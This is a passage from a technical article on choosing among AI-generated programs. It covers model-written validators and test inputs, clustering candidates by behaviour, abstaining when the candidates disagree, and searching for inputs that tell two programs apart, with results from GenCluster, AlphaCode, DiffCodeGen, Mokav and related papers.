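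1. A model writes 100 separate generator programs, each asked to produce valid inputs with the variety that the task's examples suggest.
2. The same model writes 100 separate validators. Each checks the format and every constraint, and prints "passed" or "failed".
3. The system takes one input from a generator and runs all 100 validators on it.
4. If at least 75% of the validators accept the input, the system keeps it. Otherwise it discards it.
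5. It cycles through the generators until it has 100 accepted inputs.

That is at least 10,000 short validator runs per subtask. The system then runs the candidate programs on the accepted inputs, groups the programs that produce identical outputs, and has the model compare the groups in a tournament.

Requiring all 100 validators to agree would be a mistake, because if each one independently rejected 5% of valid inputs, only 0.6% of valid inputs would pass. With a 75% threshold, independent errors like these do almost no harm, but shared errors still do. If 80 validators omit the same constraint, an input that breaks it gets at least 80 votes and is accepted. Shared omissions are likely because all the validators come from one model.

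GenCluster needs valid inputs more than most systems, because it deletes a whole group of programs if they return nothing on even one input. If 1% of the accepted inputs were invalid and correct programs crashed on them, GenCluster would keep the correct group after 100 inputs only 37% of the time.

GenCluster scored 446.75 out of 600 on the IOI 2025 problems, using the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and 5,000 candidates per subtask. Samadi and colleagues used the official graders and kept to the contestants' limit of 50 submissions per problem. The score was high enough for a gold medal and ten points above the best silver medallist's. Generating the candidates took about 7.3 billion tokens, and the tournament took about the same number.

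It is unclear how much of this is due to the validators, because the experiments vary the number of inputs, the tournament and the length of the model's reasoning, but not the 75% rule. Samadi and colleagues warn that the accepted inputs may still miss rare corner cases, so that programs which differ only in those cases end up in the same group.

The rule came from OpenAI, whose o1-ioi system used 256 random inputs per subtask and the same 75% threshold at the 2024 olympiad and scored 213 points. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that the later o3 scored 395.64 on the same problems without this pipeline. A strong enough model tests its own work as it goes, so an external pipeline adds less.

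A small version takes little compute. With five validators, the 75% rule means that four must accept an input. If each validator independently rejects 5% of valid inputs by mistake, the rule discards about 2% of valid inputs. Disputed inputs should be set aside rather than deleted. If two of the five validators reject `[(3, 3)]`, the most likely reason is that the task is unclear, and a person should look at that input.

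### How often model-written inputs expose a faulty program

TestCase-Eval, the benchmark presented in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, measures how well LLMs generate test cases. It contains 500 problems from 2024 Codeforces contests, each with 200 incorrect programs that people had submitted, for a total of 100,000. Nineteen models were evaluated on two tasks.

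In the first, the model saw only the problem and wrote up to 20 inputs. The score is the share of faulty programs that at least one input exposed. Two experienced human competitors did the same for 20 of the problems.

| Inputs written | Qwen3-32B (best model) | GPT-4.1 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 45.3% | 56.2% |
| 5 | 82.3% | 67.5% | 85.7% |
| 10 | 92.6% | 74.1% | 93.5% |
| 20 | 95.7% | 80.0% | 97.2% |

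The second test gave the model the problem and one faulty program, and asked for a single input on which that program fails. Qwen3-32B again did best of the models, with 43.8%. GPT-4.1 scored 36.5% and the human experts 93.3%. Reading the faulty code helped the experts a great deal, but it seems not to have helped the two models in the table, whose targeted inputs did no better than their first untargeted ones. Three of the nineteen models did score higher when shown the code. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B improved most, from 31.9% to 41.6%. The second test used only a sample of the faulty programs, so its figures are not strictly comparable with those from the first.

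Qwen3-32B exposed 52% of the programs that gave wrong answers but only about 21% of those that ran out of time. It also exposed a smaller share of hard faults (33%) than easy ones (53%). A fault counts as hard if only a late test in the official sequence had caught it.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would presumably score much higher on the second test. The faulty programs also came from people. A model may have a harder time finding faults in its own programs, because its tests may miss the same cases that its programs missed.

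### How many inputs are enough

Recall that when two programs differ on a share *p* of inputs, *n* independent random inputs all miss the difference with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ:

| Share of inputs that differ | Missed by 10 inputs | Missed by 50 | Missed by 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | practically never |
| 1% | 90% | 60% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 74% |

Fifty inputs, a common choice, will therefore usually miss a difference that affects one input in a hundred.

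The same formula run backwards gives a bound. When *n* inputs have shown no difference, one asks how large *p* could be before such a clean result became surprising, say less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If 50 test inputs reveal no disagreement, the 95% upper bound on the share of inputs where the programs disagree is about 6%. With 300 inputs, it is 1%. If all five candidates agree on every test input, the same bound applies to the share of inputs on which any of them differs from the others. One percent may still be a lot. For a service that handles a million requests a day, it would mean 10,000 daily requests on which the choice of program matters.

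Putting an average into the formula overstates how many bugs the inputs will catch. If one bug shows on 99% of inputs and another on 1%, the average is 50%, which suggests that ten inputs will catch almost any bug, but even fifty inputs miss the second bug 60% of the time. TestCase-Eval shows the effect on real programs. Five inputs from Qwen3-32B would have exposed 97% of the faulty programs if each had independently exposed half of them, but they exposed only 82%. Some faults are hard to trigger, and some of the five inputs probably tested the same thing.

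Everything here assumes that the inputs are drawn independently from the distribution of interest, normally the inputs the program will receive in use. A random sample from last month's logs comes close, as long as next month's inputs are similar. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* notes that fuzzing also allows statistical guarantees, such as an estimate of the chance that the next input reveals a bug. But this estimate applies to the fuzzer's next input, and fuzzers generate different inputs from the ones users send.

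Model-written inputs don't match the frequencies of real ones. They over-represent edge cases, which helps find differences between programs but makes the inputs useless for estimating how often users will encounter those differences. For example, a model may put touching intervals in a fifth of its lists when only a thousandth of real lists contain them. It may also include too few of them when testing a calendar, where meetings often run back to back.

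Model-written inputs also depend on one another. A model that writes fifty inputs in one reply avoids repeating itself, but whatever it overlooks is missing from all fifty. With sketches, five values from one category will often exercise the same behaviour, so fifty inputs from ten categories may carry little more information than ten inputs. Even ten random inputs would leave the upper bound at 26%, and ten categories picked by a model are not a random sample. If the programs do not differ on model-written inputs, one can report that result, but the 3/*n* bound does not apply. Stating a rate requires a second set of inputs, drawn at random from real use.

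## Grouping programs by behaviour and choosing a group

Running every candidate on every input produces a table of results. The usual way to choose among the candidates is to find the behaviour that most of them share. Methods differ in whether two programs must give the same results on every input, or only on most, to count as sharing a behaviour.

### Exact fingerprints

A program's *fingerprint* is the list of results that it gives on a fixed list of inputs, counting errors and timeouts as results. In exact clustering, programs with equal fingerprints form a *behavioural cluster*. With the earlier `record` function, this takes a few lines:

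```python
from collections import defaultdict

def clusters(programs, inputs):
    groups = defaultdict(list)
    for program in programs:
        fingerprint = tuple(record(program, text) for text in inputs)
        groups[fingerprint].append(program)
    return sorted(groups.values(), key=len, reverse=True)
```

Four inputs are enough to break up the interval programs:

| Input | Result of most programs | Exception | Clusters so far |
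|---|---|---|---|
| `[(1, 4), (2, 6)]` | `[(1, 6)]` | none | {A, B, C, D, E} |
| `[(5, 7), (1, 2)]` | `[(1, 2), (5, 7)]` | C: `[(5, 7)]` | {A, B, D, E}, {C} |
| `[(1, 10), (2, 3)]` | `[(1, 10)]` | D: `[(1, 3)]` | {A, B, E}, {C}, {D} |
| `[(1, 3), (3, 5)]` | `[(1, 5)]` | B: `[(1, 3), (3, 5)]` | {A, E}, {B}, {C}, {D} |

C loses an interval on the second input because it doesn't sort. It processes `(1, 2)` after `(5, 7)` and merges the two because 1 is less than 7.

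Reordering or repeating inputs does not change the final clusters. A new input can split a cluster but cannot merge two, so the largest cluster stays the same size or shrinks as inputs are added. Here it shrinks from five programs to two.

The results are no basis for choosing between programs in the same cluster. Jiang and colleagues return the shortest program from the largest cluster whose members never failed, or from the largest cluster overall if every cluster has failures. On the interval task, this rule could well return E, since `eval(text)` is shorter than `ast.literal_eval(text)` and needs no import. Length is a poor way to break the tie, because E is the slow program that executes its input as code.

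Exact clustering is also brittle. Suppose the list includes the invalid text `hello`. E raises a different exception from the others, so A and E no longer match, and the pool splits into five clusters of one.

### Distances and the most central program

He and colleagues measure how far apart two programs are. Their tool DiffCodeGen defines the distance between programs P and Q as

*d*(P, Q) = (common inputs on which P and Q differ) / (all common inputs),

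where a common input is one on which both programs have a valid result. If there are none, the distance is 1. On the four inputs above, A and E are at distance 0. Each of them is 1/4 away from B, C and D, and those three are 1/2 away from one another.

The tool then builds clusters by *average linkage*:

1. Put every program in a cluster of its own.
2. For each pair of clusters, average the distances between the members of one and the members of the other.
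3. Merge the two clusters with the smallest average.
4. Repeat until two clusters remain.

A and E merge first, at distance 0. B, C and D are then equally close to them, so the next merger is arbitrary. If B joins, the average distance from {A, B, E} to C is (1/4 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3 = 1/3, and the distance to D is the same, while C and D are still 1/2 apart. If C joins next, the resulting groups are {A, B, C, E} and {D}.

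The tool returns the *medoid* of the larger cluster, which is the program with the smallest total distance to the other members. A and E each have a total of 1/2, and B and C each have a total of 1, so the tool returns A or E. It also returns A or E if the ties are broken differently and B or C is the program left out.

A stray result has little effect on the distance between two programs, but the distance depends on how often each kind of input appears in the list. If only one of fifty inputs contains touching intervals, A and B are at distance 0.02 and look almost identical, even though they disagree about the one question that the task leaves open and B may be the program that the user wanted. Distances are therefore most informative when each kind of input appears about as often as it does in real use, which is generally not true of model-written inputs.

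### Scoring agreement without clusters

MBR-Exec, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2022, chooses a program without forming clusters. It uses a idea from statistics called minimum Bayes risk, which is to choose the answer that would be least wrong on average if each of the other answers in turn were the truth. In the version that Jiang and colleagues tested, a program earns one point each time another program gives the same result on an input, and the program with the most points is selected.

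On the first interval input, every program agrees with the other four. On each of the remaining inputs, four programs agree and one differs. A and E therefore each score 4 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 13, and B, C and D each score 4 + 3 + 3 + 0 = 10.

This is the medoid rule in another form. With *N* programs and *D* inputs, a program's score equals *D*(*N* − 1) minus *D* times its total distance to all the others. If every run counts, the program with the highest score also has the smallest total distance, so it is the medoid of the whole pool.

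Scoring can choose a program outside the largest exact cluster. Suppose that E is missing and that two other programs, F and G, return an empty list for every input. F and G form the only cluster with two members, so exact clustering picks one of them. With scoring, F and G each get 4 points for agreeing with each other, but A wins with 9 because it agrees with B, C and D on three inputs each. A also wins when the original list includes the invalid input `hello`, scoring 16 while B, C, D and E score 13 each.

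The tolerance can also lead to choosing a wrong program. Suppose two correct programs match exactly and five wrong ones share a serious bug, but each of the five also has a small bug of its own. The correct pair is the largest exact cluster, but the five wrong programs get more points for agreeing with each other. The results don't show whether the tolerance is helping or hurting.

### The bet on the largest cluster

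All of these rules rest on the assumption that correct programs behave alike while wrong ones fail in different ways. If so, correct programs fall into one cluster even when they are a minority of the pool.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes an influential early use of the idea in a system for programming contests. AlphaCode generated up to a million programs per problem and discarded those that failed the examples in the problem statement, about 99% of them. Tens of thousands could remain, but the evaluation allowed only ten submissions. To avoid using several submissions on programs that did the same thing, the system ran the programs on inputs written by a separately trained model and grouped those that gave the same outputs. It then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest. Li and colleagues found that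 this order worked best and suggested this might be because solutions can be wrong in many ways, while correct ones tend to behave the same.

With the largest model and 100,000 programs per problem, clustering raised the share of validation problems solved from 28.2% to 31.8%. With a smaller model, it raised the share from 24.2% to 28.4% with a million programs per problem and made no difference with a thousand. Li and colleagues noted that invalid inputs can still be useful for grouping. This claim is more plausible with thousands of programs than with five, because a large group of correct programs can lose some members and still be large.

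AlphaCode could make ten submissions, so it could succeed if any of its ten largest clusters was correct. Choosing a single program for a user is harder, because the largest cluster has to be correct.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *UCoder*, turn the assumption into a theorem. They suppose that two wrong programs match on a single test with probability at most *p*, which is less than 1. Two wrong programs then match on all *T* tests with probability at most *p*ᵀ, if the tests are independent. A pool of *n* programs contains fewer than *n*² pairs, so the chance that any wrong pair matches throughout is below *n*²*p*ᵀ. If no pair does, every wrong program stands alone, and two correct programs are enough to form the largest cluster. The probability that this cluster is correct is therefore at least

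1 − δ − *n*²*p*ᵀ,

where δ is the chance that the pool holds too few correct programs. (The argument also needs the tests to separate each wrong program from the correct ones.)

With 50 programs, 20 tests and *p* = 0.5, the last term is 0.24%. With *p* = 0.9, it takes about 118 tests to bring it down to 1%. But these figures depend on the step from *p* to *p*ᵀ, which fails for programs with the same bug. If two programs both omit a necessary sorting step, they match on every test, however many there are.

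Hu and colleagues found that most wrong programs in their pools were in clusters of one or two, and that accuracy rose steadily with cluster size. Even so, clustering helped only modestly when they used it to break ties among the programs that passed the most model-written tests. With 16 programs per problem, it raised the share of problems solved, averaged over four sets of contest-style problems, from 22.1% to 24.4% for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 33.2% to 33.8% for one with 14 billion. Some wrong programs do agree with each other, as Valentin and colleagues' counts show.

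### Three rules, one result

In *Semantic Voting*, Jiang and colleagues tested whether the choice of selection rule matters by applying exact clustering, the scoring rule MBR-Exec and weighted voting to the same candidates and the same recorded results. In weighted voting, a program's vote counts in proportion to the share of inputs it handled without an error. They measured *pass@1*, the share of tasks for which the chosen program passes the hidden tests.

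The experiment covered 18 configurations, combining three Gemini models, three settings for thinking length, and two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Each configuration used 50 candidates and usually 50 inputs per problem. Exact clustering scored between 0.79 points below and 0.61 points above weighted voting, and between 0.61 points below and 1.22 points above MBR-Exec. None of these differences was statistically significant when the researchers recomputed them on 10,000 random resamples of the problems.

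The source of the inputs mattered more. For three configurations, Jiang and colleagues kept a pool of 100 candidates fixed and changed only the inputs. The effect was largest for Gemini 3 Flash at the medium setting (pass@1, in percent):

| Inputs | Exact clustering | Weighted voting | MBR-Exec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 97.2 | 97.9 | 96.5 |
| Written directly by a model | 95.8 | 95.8 | 94.4 |
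| Random values | 89.4 | 89.4 | 88.7 |
| The task's own examples | 86.6 | 86.6 | 85.9 |

Changing the inputs moved the score by up to 11.3 points, while changing the rule moved it by at most 1.4. In the other two configurations, changing the inputs moved the score by up to 5.8 points. Most of the benefit comes from having a model write inputs at all, since using sketches scored only 0.6 to 2.1 points higher than writing the inputs directly.

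The number of inputs had less effect. In a separate run with 50 candidates, pass@1 rose from 95.1% with five inputs to 97.0% with thirty, a gain of three problems out of 164, and did not rise further with more inputs. The average number of clusters kept growing slowly, but the new clusters did not lead to more correct choices.

Jiang and colleagues emphasise that the best of the three rules beats majority voting by 19 to 52 points, but this version of majority voting discards a program after any error, so the gap is little evidence about clustering. The cheapest alternative, returning the first candidate with valid syntax, is a more useful baseline. Exact clustering did better than this baseline in 7 configurations, equally well in 4 and worse in 7, with differences from −1.9 to +1.8 points. On HumanEval+, the baseline rests on one saved run per model. Generating fifty programs to choose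 one brought almost no benefit for the extra money on these problems.

Better selection could improve scores only slightly on these benchmarks. The first valid program solved 91% to 97% of the problems, and the largest cluster held 38 to 48 of the 50 candidates on average, so a random pick would usually come from it. A correct program was available but not chosen on only 1.5% to 2.7% of problems, depending on the benchmark and the rule. Sampling can also lower the score. On MBPP+, Gemini 3 Flash solved 95.2% of problems with one answer at temperature zero, but only 91.0% to 92.3% when the three rules were used to choose from samples drawn at temperature 0.8 with medium or high thinking.

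In the same data, grouping programs by their syntax trees, after renaming the variables and without running any code, came within 1.8 to 3.1 points of the best execution-based rule in three configurations. But it never beat choosing the first valid program, so this is weak evidence for comparing source code.

### DiffCodeGen: fuzzing instead of model calls

Harder problems leave more room for improvement. He et al. tested DiffCodeGen on LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, with 18 candidates per problem. They obtained the candidates by sampling the same prompt repeatedly, by rewording it in harmless ways, and, for models they could run themselves, by beam search, which keeps the most probable partial texts at each step.

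The tool picks one candidate as a reference and runs a coverage-guided fuzzer on it for about a minute. It then runs all 18 candidates on the inputs the fuzzer kept, groups the candidates by behaviour using average linkage, and selects a medoid. If the task asks for a function rather than a complete script, a model first writes a driver that turns the fuzzer's bytes into arguments. This step failed in 3% to 8% of cases, and the tool then returned the reference candidate without testing it.

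Grouping programs by behaviour and choosing a group raised pass@1 in every setting, by 0.5 to 13.5 points over taking a single program. GPT-4o mini gained the most, from 40.9% to 54.4%. GPT-5 nano, which started at 88.5%, reached 91.2% with repeated sampling. Most of the benefit comes from the first few candidates. GPT-4.1 nano scored 47.4% with one candidate, 51.9% with four, 53.8% with eight and 54.4% with eighteen.

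Fuzzing only the reference is a weakness because coverage cannot guide the fuzzer to a case that the reference omits. He and colleagues argue that the choice of reference should matter little because all candidates implement the same description. Fuzzing every candidate would still be safer, though it would take longer.

He and colleagues also compared DiffCodeGen with two methods that use a model during selection. In their version of majority voting, the model writes tests for each candidate, and the candidate with the most agreement wins. SkyCoder is the system S* without the public tests that S* normally relies on. It has a model write inputs and scores each pair of candidates by whether their outputs match. All three methods had 18 candidates, and the first six rows are sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, in billions of parameters (pass@1, in percent):

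| Model | One program | Majority vote | SkyCoder | DiffCodeGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| 1.5B | 7.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 13.5 |
| 3B | 7.0 | 25.9 | 22.6 | 26.2 |
| 7B | 29.4 | 37.5 | 35.6 | 38.9 |
| 14B | 44.8 | 50.8 | 46.1 | 47.9 |
| 32B | 47.4 | 45.5 | 44.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.9 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 54.4 |

Without public tests, SkyCoder beats majority voting on only three of the seven models, so its more elaborate selection does no better than a vote. Voting wins by 2.9 points with the 14B model, and with the 32B model both methods do worse than taking a single program. He et al. ran each comparison only once, so the narrow wins, such as 26.2 against 25.9, could be luck.

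DiffCodeGen's clearer advantage is that it uses less time and fewer input tokens. With the 7B model on the researchers' own hardware, it finished the benchmark in 47 minutes, while majority voting took 2.7 hours. The paper describes this as one-fifth of the time, but it is about 29%. With GPT-4o mini, accessed over the internet, DiffCodeGen took 22 minutes and SkyCoder took 9.9 hours. With the 7B model, DiffCodeGen used 1.1 million input tokens, compared with 6.9 million for voting and 27.2 million for SkyCoder. Rewording the prompt 18 times raises DiffCodeGen's total to 6.9 million, about the same as voting, because the model must process each version separately.

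The reduction in output tokens was smaller, about 0.6 million compared with SkyCoder and 1 million compared with voting. Fuzzing, which the researchers ran on a 64-core machine, took most of the running time. For a single task, it takes roughly a minute.

Clustering contributes little to the result. With GPT-4.1 nano, taking the medoid of the whole pool gave 53.4%, and splitting the pool into two clusters first gave 54.4%, a difference of five tasks in 511. With three to five clusters, the score was between 53.0% and 53.6%. This fits the finding by Jiang and colleagues that the selection rule matters little once the test results are available.

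Replacing the clustering with a model judge that read the same inputs and outputs also made little difference for the two stronger models. For GPT-4.1 nano, a judge that rated each candidate from 1 to 10 raised pass@1 from 46.4% to 50.9%. The judge was GPT-4.1 mini, a stronger model than the one that wrote the programs, so the gain may come from the judge's own ability to solve the problems. Judging added about 14 million tokens to each evaluation.

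### Abstaining when the candidates disagree

All the rules so far always return a program. In the runs by Jiang and colleagues, when exact clustering missed a correct program that was among the 50 candidates, the largest cluster averaged 25.6 candidates, well below the usual 38 to 48. Low agreement is thus a warning sign, and one response is *abstention*, which means returning no program, or calling in a person, when the candidates agree too little.

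Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, use exact clustering and treat the largest cluster's share of the pool as a confidence score. If the share reaches a chosen threshold, their system returns a program from that cluster. Otherwise it abstains. For LiveCodeBench they generated 100 programs per task, half with GPT-4o and half with Claude 3 Haiku, and had GPT-4o write the inputs. On 212 tasks, the results were:

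| Rule | Tasks answered | Wrong answers among those returned |
|---|---|---|
| Return a random program | 100% | about 65% |
| Return the largest cluster's program | 100% | about 49% |
| Abstain, threshold set for 2% errors | about 37% | at most 2% |
| Abstain, threshold set for no errors | about 16% | none seen |

Keeping the error rate low means that the system also withholds correct programs. The largest cluster was right on about 108 tasks, but the 2% threshold let through only about 78. This trade-off may be worthwhile for an unattended system, but perhaps not for a programmer who will read the code anyway.

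The error rates are less certain than they look. About 33 answers passed the strictest threshold, and none were wrong, but by the 3/*n* rule that is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%. Ravuri and Amarasinghe also set their thresholds on the same tasks they used to measure the errors, which tends to make the measured rates too low. They excluded seven tasks that accept several correct outputs, which they found while inspecting tasks whose largest cluster was wrong. With those tasks included, the 2% threshold covers 31.1% of tasks instead of 36.8%.

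They also give a mathematical guarantee. Suppose that a behaviour's true share is *C*, meaning that the model produces it with probability *C*. If *C* is below the threshold τ, the probability that *n* programs nevertheless show a share of τ or more is at most

exp(−*n* × *D*(τ‖*C*)),

where *D*(τ‖*C*) = τ ln(τ/*C*) + (1 − τ) ln((1 − τ)/(1 − *C*)) measures how far apart the two shares are. With 100 programs, a true share of 30% and a threshold of 50%, this comes to about 1 in 6,000. Small pools are much less reliable. If a model produces some behaviour 30% of the time, at least three of five programs will show it in about 16% of pools.

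The guarantee covers the size of the cluster, not whether its programs are correct. If a model makes the same mistake 80% of the time, generating more programs makes the mistake more likely to pass the threshold. Ravuri and Amarasinghe saw this on HumanEval, where four wrong programs received high confidence because the model had misread the tasks. After they added one clarifying sentence to each description, the model solved all four tasks with high confidence.

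A threshold chosen for one model and set of inputs does not carry over to another. When the researchers set each model's threshold so that accuracy matched its average without clustering, GPT-4o gave wrong answers on 4.1% of tasks and GPT-4.1 mini on 11.9%. The inputs matter because a new input can split clusters but never merge them. The interval programs all agree after one input, but after four the largest cluster contains 40% of them. On LiveCodeBench, Ravuri and Amarasinghe saw no errors above a share of 57%, so a system with that threshold would return an interval program after the first input and abstain after the fourth.

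The share must also come from exact clusters, in which all programs behave alike. Cutting the interval programs into two clusters by average linkage puts four of the five together, a share of 80%, though only A and E behave alike. He et al. count a task as high-confidence when at least 90% of the candidates fall in the largest cluster. They report 293 such tasks with two clusters and none with three or more, and take this as support for using two. But no task could have qualified with three or more, because if 18 programs must form three clusters, the largest can hold at most 16, or 89%.

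## Searching for an input on which two programs disagree

Two programs in the same cluster have agreed on every input so far, but they may differ on one that hasn't been tried. Suppose A and D have run on the task's own example and on `[(5, 7), (1, 2)]`. They agree both times, so they share a cluster, even though D is wrong about nested intervals. Exposing the difference requires a search for an input on which these two programs disagree. The methods below run roughly from weakest to strongest. The later ones need more set-up, but they try more inputs and can sometimes cover all of them.

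A cluster of 40 programs contains 780 pairs, but 39 searches are enough if each compares the same representative with a different member of the cluster. If two members differ on some input, at least one of them also differs from the representative on that input. Each distinguishing input should then be run on every program in the pool, since it may split other clusters too.

### Reading both programs

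In the line that merges two intervals, A stores `max(merged[-1][1], end)` and D stores `end`. These values differ only if the next interval ends before the current one. Because the intervals are sorted, the next one can't start before the current one, and if both start at the same point, the shorter comes first. So the next interval must lie inside the current one, starting later and ending earlier. The smallest such case, counting from zero, is `[(0, 3), (1, 2)]`, for which A returns `[(0, 3)]` and D returns `[(0, 2)]`.

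A model can reason the same way if the prompt contains both programs, the task and one valid input. Running both programs on the input it proposes shows whether their outputs differ, so Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen do this whenever a model claims to have separated two programs in a cluster. The check is necessary even for very similar programs. Dristi and Dwyer asked models for inputs that would separate pairs of programs differing by one small edit. Kimi K2.5's inputs did so 93% of the time, but Qwen 2.5 Coder's did so only 43% of the time.

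If a model wrongly claims that two programs disagree on an input, running each program once on that input exposes the mistake. A wrong claim that the programs are equivalent is more dangerous, because running them on any one input may not expose it.

### Mokav: asking again with feedback

If the first proposal fails, one can ask again and include what happened. Etemadi, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Mokav*, built a tool that does this in up to ten rounds:

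1. Run both programs on an example input on which they agree.
2. Record the shared output, and look for a variable that takes a value in one program that it never takes in the other.
3. Give the model both programs, a model-written description of each, the example and these observations, and ask for ten new inputs.
4. Run both programs on all ten. Stop if any input separates them.
5. Otherwise, report the results for the first of the ten and ask again.

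Two programs' variable values can differ even when their outputs match. On `[(1, 10), (2, 3), (3, 10)]`, A and D both return `[(1, 10)]`. But D's list briefly holds `(1, 3)`, which A's list never does, before the last interval restores the 10. A model that detects this only has to remove the last interval to make the outputs differ.

Etemadi and colleagues tested Mokav on 1,535 pairs of Python programs from Codeforces. Each pair consisted of one person's last wrong submission and the same person's first accepted one, so every pair really differed. With GPT-3.5, the tool separated 58.9% of the pairs in one round, 76.4% in four and 81.7% in ten. GPT-4o reached 85.5%. Those models are now history, and a current one would presumably do much better, but the experiments that removed parts of the prompt are still useful:

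| Version of Mokav with GPT-3.5 | Pairs separated |
|---|---|
| Complete | 81.7% |
| Without the descriptions | 80.4% |
| Without outputs and variable values | 79.4% |
| Without the example input and everything derived from it | 26.3% |
| One input per round, temperature zero | 51.7% |

The example input matters most by far, because it shows the model what a valid input looks like. The execution data, which the paper presents as central, adds about two points. Five repeats of the complete version ranged from 80.1% to 81.7%, so the descriptions may add nothing. Most of the gain from later rounds apparently comes from trying again.

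Pynguin, a conventional test generator, found a distinguishing input for only 4.9% of the pairs. The comparison put it at a disadvantage, because the researchers had converted the scripts into functions that declare no argument types, which gave it little information for choosing inputs.

Mokav did worse on longer programs, separating 96% of the shortest tenth of the pairs and 72% of the longest tenth. Every version failed to separate 178 of the pairs, most of which required exact arithmetic. In one of these pairs, the programs differ only in that the first computes `int(n / k)` and the second `int(n // k)` before testing whether the result is odd. The division in the first program produces a floating-point number, which cannot hold every whole number above 2⁵³. With *k* = 1 and *n* = 9,007,199,254,740,993, the first program gets an even number and the second an odd one.

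### Letting a script try the numbers

A model may guess the right kind of input, such as a very large *n*, but choose a specific number on which the programs agree. It can then write a script that draws many random inputs of that kind. If *n* goes up to 10¹⁸ and *k* up to 100, more than a quarter of random draws make the two division programs disagree, so a few dozen draws are enough.

*BACE*, which adapted this method from Mokav, includes tests that both programs already pass in the prompt for the script. For A and D, the prompt would list the overlapping pair and the unsorted pair as inputs on which the programs agree, and ask for a script that generates inputs of other kinds. If the programs agree on a thousand generated inputs, the next prompt can include a few of those inputs with their outputs and ask for a different kind. Each round still takes one model call, but it tries a thousand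 inputs instead of ten.

### Fuzzing both programs together

The scripts cover only the kinds of input that the model included. A fuzzer can search more widely by using feedback from both programs at once, and Dristi and Dwyer's tool DIFUZZI automates the set-up. First, a model writes a generator that turns the fuzzer's raw bytes into an input for the task. For a binary search, for example, the generator builds a sorted list of distinct numbers and picks a target that may or may not be in it.

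DIFUZZI then checks that the generator compiles, that it produces an input from each of 100 random byte strings, and that the reference program finishes normally on all of these inputs. If a check fails, the model receives the error messages and repairs the generator, with three attempts in total. Once the generator passes, the fuzzer runs both programs on each input and keeps mutating the inputs that reach new code in either program. It ignores new code reached in the generator itself. The user can set the search to stop at the first disagreement.

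Across 500 pairs of programs, the share of generated inputs on which the two programs agreed had a rank correlation of 0.94 with their agreement on the benchmarks' own tests. The best model judge reached 0.86. Only 8 of about 459,000 generated inputs made a reference program fail.

That last figure is weaker evidence of validity than it seems. A accepts the backwards interval in `[(6, 4), (5, 8)]` without an error, so the check would count this input as valid. The check also needs a trusted reference program, which a pool of candidates doesn't have. If the chosen reference crashes on an empty list, the repair step will change the generator to avoid empty lists, and the search will never expose the bug. For candidate programs, a validator written from the task description should replace this check.

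DIFUZZI rewards new coverage in either program, whether or not the two behave differently. A fuzzer can also reward divergence directly, by keeping an input if it sends the programs down a new combination of paths or makes their internal values differ. For example, a fuzzer that compares the values of `merged` would keep `[(1, 10), (2, 3), (3, 10)]` even if it reached no new branch. Lowering the last 10 to 9 would then make the outputs differ.

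### Solving for a difference

*Symbolic execution* runs a program on symbols instead of numbers and records which conditions hold along each path. Suppose the input is the list (*a*, *b*), (*c*, *d*), where *a* < *b* and *c* < *d*. On the path where the first interval starts earlier and the second merges into it, *a* < *c* ≤ *b*. There, A returns (*a*, max(*b*, *d*)) and D returns (*a*, *d*), so their outputs differ when max(*b*, *d*) ≠ *d*. A constraint solver looks for numbers that satisfy this and the earlier conditions. It might return *a* = 0, *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *d* = 2, the nested pair found earlier by reading the code.

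If the solver shows that no such numbers exist on any path, it has proved the two programs equivalent for lists of two intervals, which fuzzing cannot do however many inputs it tries.

The difficulty is the number of paths. Ten intervals can arrive in 10! orders, and after sorting, each of the last nine either merges or starts a new interval, so there are 10! × 2⁹ paths, or nearly two billion. *Concolic execution* avoids some of this by running the program on a real input, recording the conditions along that one path, and solving for an input that takes a different path. Luo, Zhao and colleagues write in *Agentic Concolic Execution* that two problems remain, scale and the difficulty of modelling everything a programming language and its environment can do. In the interval task, even parsing the text would be hard to model, so the analysis would start after that step.

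*Oracle-guided Program Selection from Large Language Models* (Fan, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system for choosing among AI-written programs. The system generates inputs on which sampled programs give different outputs, then has a model choose among those outputs. With an older generation of models, it improved pass@1 by 3.6% to 7% on HumanEval and MBPP compared with CodeT, which selects programs by their agreement with model-written tests. The inputs also exposed ambiguous task descriptions and wrong reference solutions in the benchmarks. According to Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, the system finds its inputs by fuzzing and symbolic execution, both of which tend to fail when a task places complicated constraints on its input.

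### What can be proved

Program equivalence is undecidable. Let P be a program that returns 0, and let Q be a program that runs another program M and then returns 0. P and Q are equivalent exactly when M finishes. A method that decided equivalence for all pairs would therefore decide whether any given program finishes, and Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for all programs. Rice's theorem of 1953 extends the result to every non-trivial question about what a program computes.

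Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, set a time limit and treat a timeout as an output like any other, so comparing two programs on a single input always finishes. However, there are still too many inputs to compare the programs on all of them.

For restricted kinds of program, equivalence is decidable:

- If a task has few possible inputs, one can run them all.
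- If two programs have no loops and use fixed-width integers, a tool can translate the question into a Boolean formula for a solver. Two 32-bit arguments allow 2⁶⁴ combinations, far too many to run, yet solvers often settle such questions quickly. Multiplication can make them very slow.
- If the programs have loops, a tool can unroll each loop a fixed number of times. The proof then covers only inputs that stay within that limit.
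- Regular expressions in the strict sense, without references back to earlier matches, convert to finite automata, which an algorithm can compare exactly.

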